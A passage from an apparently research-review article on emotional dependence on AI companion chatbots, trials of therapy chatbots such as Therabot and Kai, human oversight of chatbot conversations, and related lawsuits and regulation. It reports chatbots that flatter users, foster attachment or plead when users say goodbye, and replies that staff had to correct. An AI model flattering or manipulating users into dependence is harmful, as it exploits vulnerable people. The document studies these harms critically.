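*Living with AI Companions* (2026), by contrast, found that sustained companionship with a Character.AI chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, and that less contact with people accounted for the link. It surveyed 1,182 users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Nearly two-thirds didn't return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully establish what happened to the people who stopped answering.

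Both could be right, since distress may lead people to a chatbot and long companionship may then reduce their contact with others. Diel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. In the randomised trials, a warmer chatbot caused attachment, constant agreement from a chatbot slightly lowered satisfaction with other people, and giving up AI slightly reduced loneliness. None of these trials shows that a chatbot has caused overdependence itself. Researchers could not ethically try to produce overdependence in volunteers, so the evidence will probably have to come from trials that try to reduce it.

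### When a chatbot relieves loneliness

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. It also cites structured mental health programmes in which chatbots reduced anxiety, with larger benefits for lonely people and those with little support. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study in which the association between companion use and greater wellbeing was strongest among very lonely adults.

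These results and the less encouraging ones can both be true if a conversation helps for an hour but does little over the next month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but the benefit shrank over the weeks and their emotional health was no better at the end. The results may also differ because a chatbot helps people who have nobody to call but displaces friends for people who have several.

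Use and dependence are worth measuring separately because they can be related to loneliness in opposite ways. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger for people with few human connections. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. The survey took place at one time, so loneliness may have caused the dependence.

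### Easier exits and time limits

An app can stop obstructing people who want to leave, largely by answering their goodbye with a plain farewell. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who got this reply left soonest. A company could train its model to reply this way and check new versions with the same audit, though this would not help users who never try to leave.

The goodbye should still be friendly. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. This is some of the most direct evidence that a distant chatbot can hurt people, and most of these participants had not been seeking a companion.

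A time limit goes further by ending the conversation for the user. Zhao and colleagues' trial is the closest test, but it removed AI completely for two weeks, paid people to comply and measured loneliness rather than recovery from overdependence. Afterwards, the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group did. The groups didn't differ significantly in the usage records that some participants shared, or in their scores for problematic use. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend abstinence as a remedy, because people also benefit from AI.

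The right limit is also hard to choose. Daily time spent with AI made no difference to how much the break helped people, although those who had used ChatGPT for longer overall benefited more. Two hours may be harmless for the man whose wife works late but harmful for a student who should be asleep. A limit users set in advance would reflect such differences better than a fixed one, but someone who has lost control may keep extending it.

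A hard cut-off is riskiest when the user is distressed, though Morrin acknowledges that the research on therapy and crisis lines doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. A company that imposes a limit could at least warn users, let them finish a difficult conversation and make an exception for a crisis.

### Reminders to take a break, or that the chatbot is an AI

A break reminder interrupts a long session and suggests stopping, but leaves the decision to the user. It may help someone who has lost track of time. It is less likely to help someone who knows how late it is and can't bear to stop. Some US states now require such reminders, but none of the trials described here tested them. A useful test would randomly assign users to get reminders or not, and measure sleep and time with other people as well as minutes in the app, because a person who leaves one chatbot after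 a reminder may just open another.

Reminding users that the chatbot is an AI addresses the belief that it has feelings rather than overdependence. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's impression that AI seems conscious by 11 points out of 100 and their belief that it really is conscious by about 5, though most still thought it wasn't. Many of Replika's most attached users knew that it was software, so they would learn nothing new from a reminder.

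A banner saying that the chatbot isn't human could hurt dependent users, though. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The banner would remind this person of being alone, possibly while they were describing something painful. A user who is ashamed of the relationship may also hide it more carefully from people who could help.

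This argument is strongest against frequent, automatic reminders in emotional conversations. It is weaker when a user asks whether the chatbot loves them or begins to believe it is trapped in the computer. In those cases the chatbot should answer honestly, and it can do so kindly. A reminder at the start of a session would probably hurt less than one that interrupts a user who is confiding something, but this also needs testing.

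### Less human-like and less agreeable chatbots

Better evidence supports making the chatbot less human-like. Kirk and colleagues' less social versions caused less attachment, and people found them just as helpful. People also liked these versions more as the weeks passed, so developers who test a less social persona for only one session would overestimate how much users will miss the warmth later.

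Changing the wrong feature may achieve nothing. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to attachment in the British trial, and a more engaging voice made no significant difference in Fang and colleagues' trial. A month may be too short for a shared history to become important, so these results don't rule out a role for memory in dependence on companions. A sudden switch to a colder model can distress people who are already attached, so a company might introduce one to new users first.

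Reducing agreement is a more modest step. The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had the same instructions on tone and style as the sycophantic one, but a second model removed approving phrases from its replies. Its users were slightly more satisfied with their social lives than users of the sycophantic version.

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality probably won't protect them, because the one they prefer may be worse for them. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Companies that want to keep these users therefore have a reason to offer sycophantic chatbots.

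### Encouraging other relationships

Developers can also train a model to support a user's other relationships. If someone says that the chatbot is the only one who understands them, it could ask who else has understood them in the past, or help them write to an old friend. It can do this without refusing to talk or sending them away. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the replies OpenAI wanted in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. The test didn't measure whether users saw more of their friends.

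Fang and colleagues' trial suggests that encouraging users to socialize may not be enough to prevent overdependence. According to an automated classifier, the text chatbot mentioned the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15%. Still, the people who used the chatbots most were lonelier and more dependent at the end. Advice to meet people is easy to ignore when it comes from a chatbot that is always available. But the trial didn't compare versions with and without the encouragement, so the heaviest users might have done worse without it.

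The replies from people in Zhao and colleagues' trial suggest a more practical approach. They didn't need to be told to socialise to ask a colleague for ideas. A chatbot could sometimes answer a question and suggest a person who would enjoy being asked the next one. An isolated user might have no such person and be hurt by the suggestion, so the chatbot would have to check first.

### Age limits and Garcia v. Character.AI

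Megan Garcia's lawsuit made dependence among minors a legal question. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, aged 14. That October she sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in federal court. She alleged that the app was defective and dangerous for children, that its characters had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations, and that he had become dependent on the app, lost sleep and grown more depressed.

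In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let the product liability claims continue as far as they concerned the app's design. Allowing design claims matters for cases about dependence, because the alleged harm comes less from one dangerous sentence than from a character that acts like a lover every night for months. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the app had caused his death.

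By then Character.AI had begun to restrict open-ended chat for under-18s. An age limit can keep children away from romantic characters, which is worthwhile whether or not the characters cause dependence. There is less reason to expect it to cure existing dependence. If Huang and colleagues are right that distressed teenagers use AI to escape, those who lose access will still be distressed and may look for an app with weaker safeguards. A company that imposes a ban should therefore also offer them support.

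The trials of attachment and sycophancy recruited adults, so their results may underestimate or overestimate the effect on children. An age limit also doesn't protect adults, and in Fang and colleagues' exploratory analysis, older participants were slightly more emotionally dependent at the end of the trial than younger ones.

### Handing over to people

The obvious remedy for a user who has no one else to talk to is another person, but giving them a phone number may not connect them with one. Moore and colleagues found that many of the 19 people whose transcripts they studied had repeated crises while talking to chatbots. They doubt that referrals to crisis lines were effective, and propose that trained responders review flagged conversations and join the chat themselves. The user would then not have to leave the conversation or explain everything again.

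They haven't tested this, and it would be expensive and intrusive. A user who has confided in a chatbot because it isn't a person may feel betrayed when a stranger appears. Asking for permission first would reduce that risk, except perhaps in an emergency.

Crisis responders are also the wrong people to handle most cases of overdependence, which involve months of poor sleep and dwindling contact with other people rather than immediate danger. Such a user may need treatment for anxiety, a regular group to attend or help repairing a friendship. The chatbot could offer to prepare a summary for a therapist or suggest a time to call someone, and remain available while the user gets used to talking to people again. A trial could compare this gradual handover with referral alone and count how many users were still in contact with another person three months later.

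## Clinical trials, human oversight and legal requirements

Some researchers want trained people to join chatbot conversations when a user is in danger. Staff in a few clinical trials already do something similar. In the best-known trial, they read every reply an AI therapist sent and contacted the user if something was wrong. The trial is good evidence that a purpose-built tool can relieve symptoms under those conditions, but most people who turn to a chatbot for support use one that nobody monitors.

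### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States began developing Therabot in 2019. They trained an LLM on expert-selected mental health conversations based mainly on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the trial in March 2025.

The Therabot trial had 210 adult participants, according to National Elf Service's commentary *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Of these, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly gave 106 people access to Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

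According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures compare users with their own starting point, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot users improved by 7.9 points over eight weeks, while people on the waiting list improved by 4.2. The difference of 3.7 points is a better estimate of the app's effect.

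At eight weeks, the benefit was 0.79 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.63 for weight concerns. Both are substantial, but the estimate for weight concerns is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 1.18.

Participants knew whether they had the app, and they rated their own symptoms. Jacobson compares the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial saw a therapist, so the comparison relies on other studies with different patients. About 60% of the participants had a university degree, and people who volunteer to try an AI therapist probably like the idea more than most people do.

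### Staff interventions and what they prevented

Therabot's staff intervened 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all, so staff corrected the chatbot roughly once for every 2,100 messages, or once for every eight users. At the same rate per user, an app with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections in two months.

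*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on a later pilot study, describes the Therabot trial as having had no adverse events. This can be true even though staff intervened 28 times, because an unsafe reply doesn't always injure anyone. But a reader who saw only that description would not know how much work went into keeping people safe. The trial also can't show what would have happened without those interventions. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

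Only seven people withdrew over the eight weeks. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist, and Jacobson said he had not expected them to "almost treat the software like a friend". The researchers see this bond as a strength because people who trust their therapist tend to do better. But a warm chatbot can also make people attached without improving their wellbeing, as happened in the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. The Therabot team measured the bond, satisfaction and use, but National Elf Service does not list dependence among the trial's outcomes.

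### Trials against a workbook, ChatGPT and group therapy

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), the team behind an app called Limbic Care compared it with a digital workbook containing the same CBT lessons and exercises, which is a harder comparison to beat than a waiting list. They randomly assigned 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either the app or the workbook. Over six weeks, the app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long using it, but the two groups' symptoms improved by about the same amount.

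The CBT material may therefore have caused most of the improvement in both groups. Or both groups may have improved mainly because time passed. The trial can't rule this out because everyone got some form of help. People who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger fall in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

Adverse events did not differ between the app and the workbook. But the researchers had excluded anyone who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so this result is weak evidence of how the app handles a crisis.

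*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On the same depression questionnaire as in the Therabot trial, ChatMind's users improved by 2.7 points more than people without a chatbot, and ChatGPT's users by 2.5 points more. Both differences are below the 3.3 points that the researchers treat as the smallest meaningful change. Neither chatbot showed a clear benefit for anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression.

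The trial found no significant difference between the two chatbots, but it was too small to show that they work equally well. ChatMind could plausibly have been better or worse than ChatGPT by more than two points. Only 39% of its users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's. Kuta and colleagues give conflicting dropout figures. They report in the text that 64% of the ChatMind group answered the final survey, but in a table they class 66% of that group as dropouts.

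Nobody reported a safety incident, but a harmful reply could easily have gone unreported. The researchers relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards and asked users only to confirm each week that they had done their sessions.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) reported the largest of these trials in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. They assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users ended up 2.17 points better off than the therapy group and 2.15 better off than those on the waiting list. Kai's users were also less depressed than those on the waiting list, but post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

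The two anxiety figures are almost identical, so group therapy did no better than waiting. Kai therefore outperformed a treatment that wasn't reducing anxiety in this trial, and a more effective course of therapy might have given a different result. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to her interview with HCPLive.

Kai's advantage for anxiety remained three months later, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). No serious adverse events occurred, and brief increases in distress were about equally rare with Kai (4 of 336 people) and in group therapy (5 of 331). Shoshani told PsyPost that the system can also pass a user to a human when safety requires it. Kai's results therefore don't show how a chatbot performs alone.

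| App | Compared with | Effect on symptoms | Safety record | Continued use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | Better for depression, anxiety and weight concerns | 15 safety interventions, 13 corrected replies | 7 of 210 people withdrew |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | No overall difference | Similar adverse events in both groups | Opened 2.4 times as often as the workbook |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT or no chatbot | Better than no chatbot on one depression scale; no clear difference from ChatGPT | No incidents reported | 39% completed all sessions |
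| Kai | Group therapy or waiting list | Less anxiety than either | No serious adverse events | 61% active through week 12 |

The safety figures for the last three apps measure what happened to users, not how often the chatbot wrote something it shouldn't have. None of the four trials lists dependence among its main outcomes, so high use counts as a success in all of them, although some of the heaviest users might be unable to stop.

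### What the pooled trials add

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 39 randomised trials and found small average benefits of 0.31 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. A benefit of 0.31 means the average chatbot user ends up less depressed than about 62% of the comparison group. For depression, the benefit was larger in people with a clinical condition (0.64) and close to zero in people without significant symptoms (0.07).

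Only eight of the trials tested generative chatbots, and their combined result was not statistically significant. Sohn and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials and don't treat it as proof that the chatbots don't work. They rated 35 of the 39 trials as having a high risk of bias, mostly because participants knew which treatment they had and reported their own outcomes. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished.

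*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials of chatbots that deliver CBT. It found a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression but almost none for anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from prepared material, so these trials are weak evidence about today's LLMs.

The most worrying finding in Sohn and colleagues' review is that in 23 of the 39 trials, researchers reported neither systematic safety monitoring nor data on adverse events. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* similarly found that only 18% of studies used a protocol to detect risk and 16% used one for harmful content. When no harm is reported in this literature, it is often because nobody was looking for it.

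One of the 39 trials tested the scripted version of Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, with 700 women at high risk. It didn't test the generative feature that probably gave the dieting advice. A good trial result applies to the version tested, and a company can change an LLM-based product far more easily than it can run another trial.

The evidence is weaker still for the general-purpose assistants that most people use. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of these models in clinical tasks. Only seven collected data from live use, and the rest used invented cases or existing records. The review concludes that the evidence does not support routine use without supervision, particularly for judging risk, responding to a crisis or providing therapy.

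Diel and colleagues point out that the trials mostly test specialised tools with clinical oversight, whereas the most serious reports of harm, including those of suicides and delusions, mostly involve general-purpose chatbots that people used on their own. Therabot's results therefore can't establish that ChatGPT is safe for someone using it alone, and a lawsuit about ChatGPT is poor evidence against Therabot.

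### Three ways to involve people

Human oversight can mean that staff read everything, that they read only what software flags, or that the tool refers users to an outside service and nobody at the company reads anything.

| Form of oversight | When a person can step in | Who may be missed | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | When staff reach the message, usually after the user has seen the reply | People whose danger the reviewer doesn't recognise | Staff read everything, including harmless confidences |
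| Review of flagged conversations | Once software raises a flag and someone is free to read it | People whose messages the software doesn't flag | Staff read some of the most sensitive conversations, including wrongly flagged ones |
| Referral to an outside service | When the user makes contact | People who don't call | Low, because the user decides what to tell the service |

Having staff review every reply catches the most problems, but even Therabot's staff read replies only after the chatbot had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they had to contact the participant and correct it. Approving each reply before sending it would prevent some harm, but it would make users wait, possibly for hours at night.

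Staff can also review conversations long after they happen. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a trial of a generative version of Woebot. After the trial, a review of all the generated text found no failures of the safeguards that the team had defined in advance. Such a review can help developers fix the next version, but it comes too late to help someone who was in danger during the trial.

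Under the second approach, software selects what a person reads. In the pilot described in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor students' exchanges with a CBT chatbot. The system was set up to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up by a person, and staff also checked in with students periodically. No alerts occurred, so the pilot could not test whether the follow-up would have been quick or helpful. The regular check-ins are sensible because they give a quiet student a chance to mention something the software missed.

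Referral is the cheapest option and the easiest to provide around the clock, but it does not ensure that users call for help. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, in addition to the staff's checks. ChatMind directed users to national helplines.

Saltz and Leibowicz describe a more active method of referral called Question, Persuade, Refer. It trains ordinary people to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and guide them to it. One person they consulted asked whether a chatbot could do this instead of acting as an emergency service. A chatbot can ask about suicide at any hour, but these trials have not yet tested whether it can persuade someone to contact another person.

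### Nights, large numbers and privacy

Dartmouth reports that Therabot's use rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Heinz said the team had to be ready to intervene "possibly right away". Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires more than four full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

If a reviewer needed ten seconds to check each user message and its reply, checking all 27,600 in the Therabot trial would take about 77 hours, or just under ten hours a week over eight weeks. For a million equally active users, the same work would need more than 2,200 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time on harmless messages and could overlook harmful ones when tired.

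Reviewing only flagged conversations takes far fewer people. In the earlier example, the classifier with the middle threshold would flag 11,410 of a million users. Reading one conversation from each flagged user, at ten minutes per conversation, would take 48 people one working week. That is feasible for a large company, but it would also need reviewers on weekends, because a conversation flagged on Friday night should be read before Monday.

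Another solution is to limit when people can use the tool. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* allowed participants to use a therapy chatbot only during scheduled sessions, to keep the timing of treatment consistent. A clinic could do the same so that staff are present whenever the chatbot is in use. Users would then lose the constant availability that draws many of them to chatbots.

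Even with more staff, reviewers would have to make difficult judgements. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If reviewers sent the police to every high-risk user, most of the visits would therefore be to people who would have survived without one. A call from someone trained to ask questions is a better first response unless the danger is immediate.

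Clinicians also usually know more about the person. A past suicide attempt is among the strongest predictors of a later one, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems cannot access this history and have no safe way to ask for it that complies with US health privacy law. A reviewer who sees only one flagged conversation has a similar problem. Giving reviewers the user's older conversations would help them judge the danger but would further reduce the user's privacy.

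Having staff read users' conversations can also affect safety. Jacobson thinks people felt comfortable with Therabot partly because it would not judge them. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer disclosed more, and feared judgement less, than those who believed a human operated it. If users learn that staff read everything, some may stop mentioning the thoughts staff most need to know about. Keeping the review secret would be worse, because users would be confiding in strangers without agreeing to it.

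Automated monitoring could reduce how much human reviewers have to read. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* presents a tool that checks therapy chatbots' conversations and argues for continuous oversight that is independent of the chatbot. An outside monitor has less reason to overlook harm than the company running the chatbot, but it would also give another organisation access to the conversations, so it would need strict limits on what it keeps.

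In a reasonable arrangement for a purpose-built app, software would check every conversation and people would promptly review serious flags. They would also review a random sample of unflagged conversations to measure what the software misses. The app should explain these checks before the user first confides in it. Slingshot's audit of Ash shows that a company can check real conversations from users who agree to share them, but nobody has compared different forms of oversight in a trial.

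### Medical regulators

Clinicians accept a duty of care when they treat a patient, and the law limits when and how they may take steps such as calling for an emergency rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast this with AI, which has no such duty. If a chatbot fails someone, the company that provides it or a professional who supervises it has to be responsible.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any mental health chatbot by November 2026, according to GAO, and completing a trial does not amount to authorisation. The generative version of Woebot was an investigational device, which people could use only within an approved clinical trial. Diel and colleagues report that an FDA advisory committee on digital health and the UK's medicines and devices regulator have both said LLM-based mental health apps ought to be safe.

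The Therabot trial shows why that principle needs a more precise standard. A regulator would have to decide whether one corrected reply for every eight users is acceptable, whether the company must keep paying people to make corrections, and which updates require new tests. Without a rule on updates, a company could get one chatbot authorised and then sell a different one.

### Laws and the failures they address

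Several US states have passed laws that restrict the use of AI for mental health, according to Diel and colleagues. Saltz and Leibowicz cite California's SB 243 as part of emerging regulation on AI and suicide prevention. Some states require a crisis protocol, which addresses the most urgent failure. Regulators can easily check that a company has a protocol and displays a crisis line, but checking that the right users see the crisis line is harder, as ChatGPT Health's misplaced alerts showed.

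Limits on offering AI as therapy address the risk that users will trust a product more because it sounds like a clinician. These limits can protect people from unproven treatments, but a limit based on how a company markets its product would not cover the general-purpose assistants that most people use for support. Strict limits on purpose-built apps could even push more users towards these assistants, which have less clinical supervision.

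China's July 2026 rules on humanlike AI services go further on attachment, banning virtual partners for minors and the inducement of emotional dependence. The ban on virtual partners is fairly clear if the company can establish a user's age. The ban on inducing dependence is harder to apply because dependence is difficult to measure and to trace to the app. Regulators could more easily check for specific behaviour, such as a character that pleads with users when they say goodbye.

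Some US states require reminders to take a break, though trials have not yet shown that these reduce dependence. Neither a reminder nor a crisis protocol would help a user whose tool forgets a past eating disorder and supplies a fasting plan, or whose companion starts giving colder replies after an update. A law could address these failures by requiring companies to let users inspect and correct stored memories, to test a new model before it replaces the old one, and to give notice of non-urgent changes.
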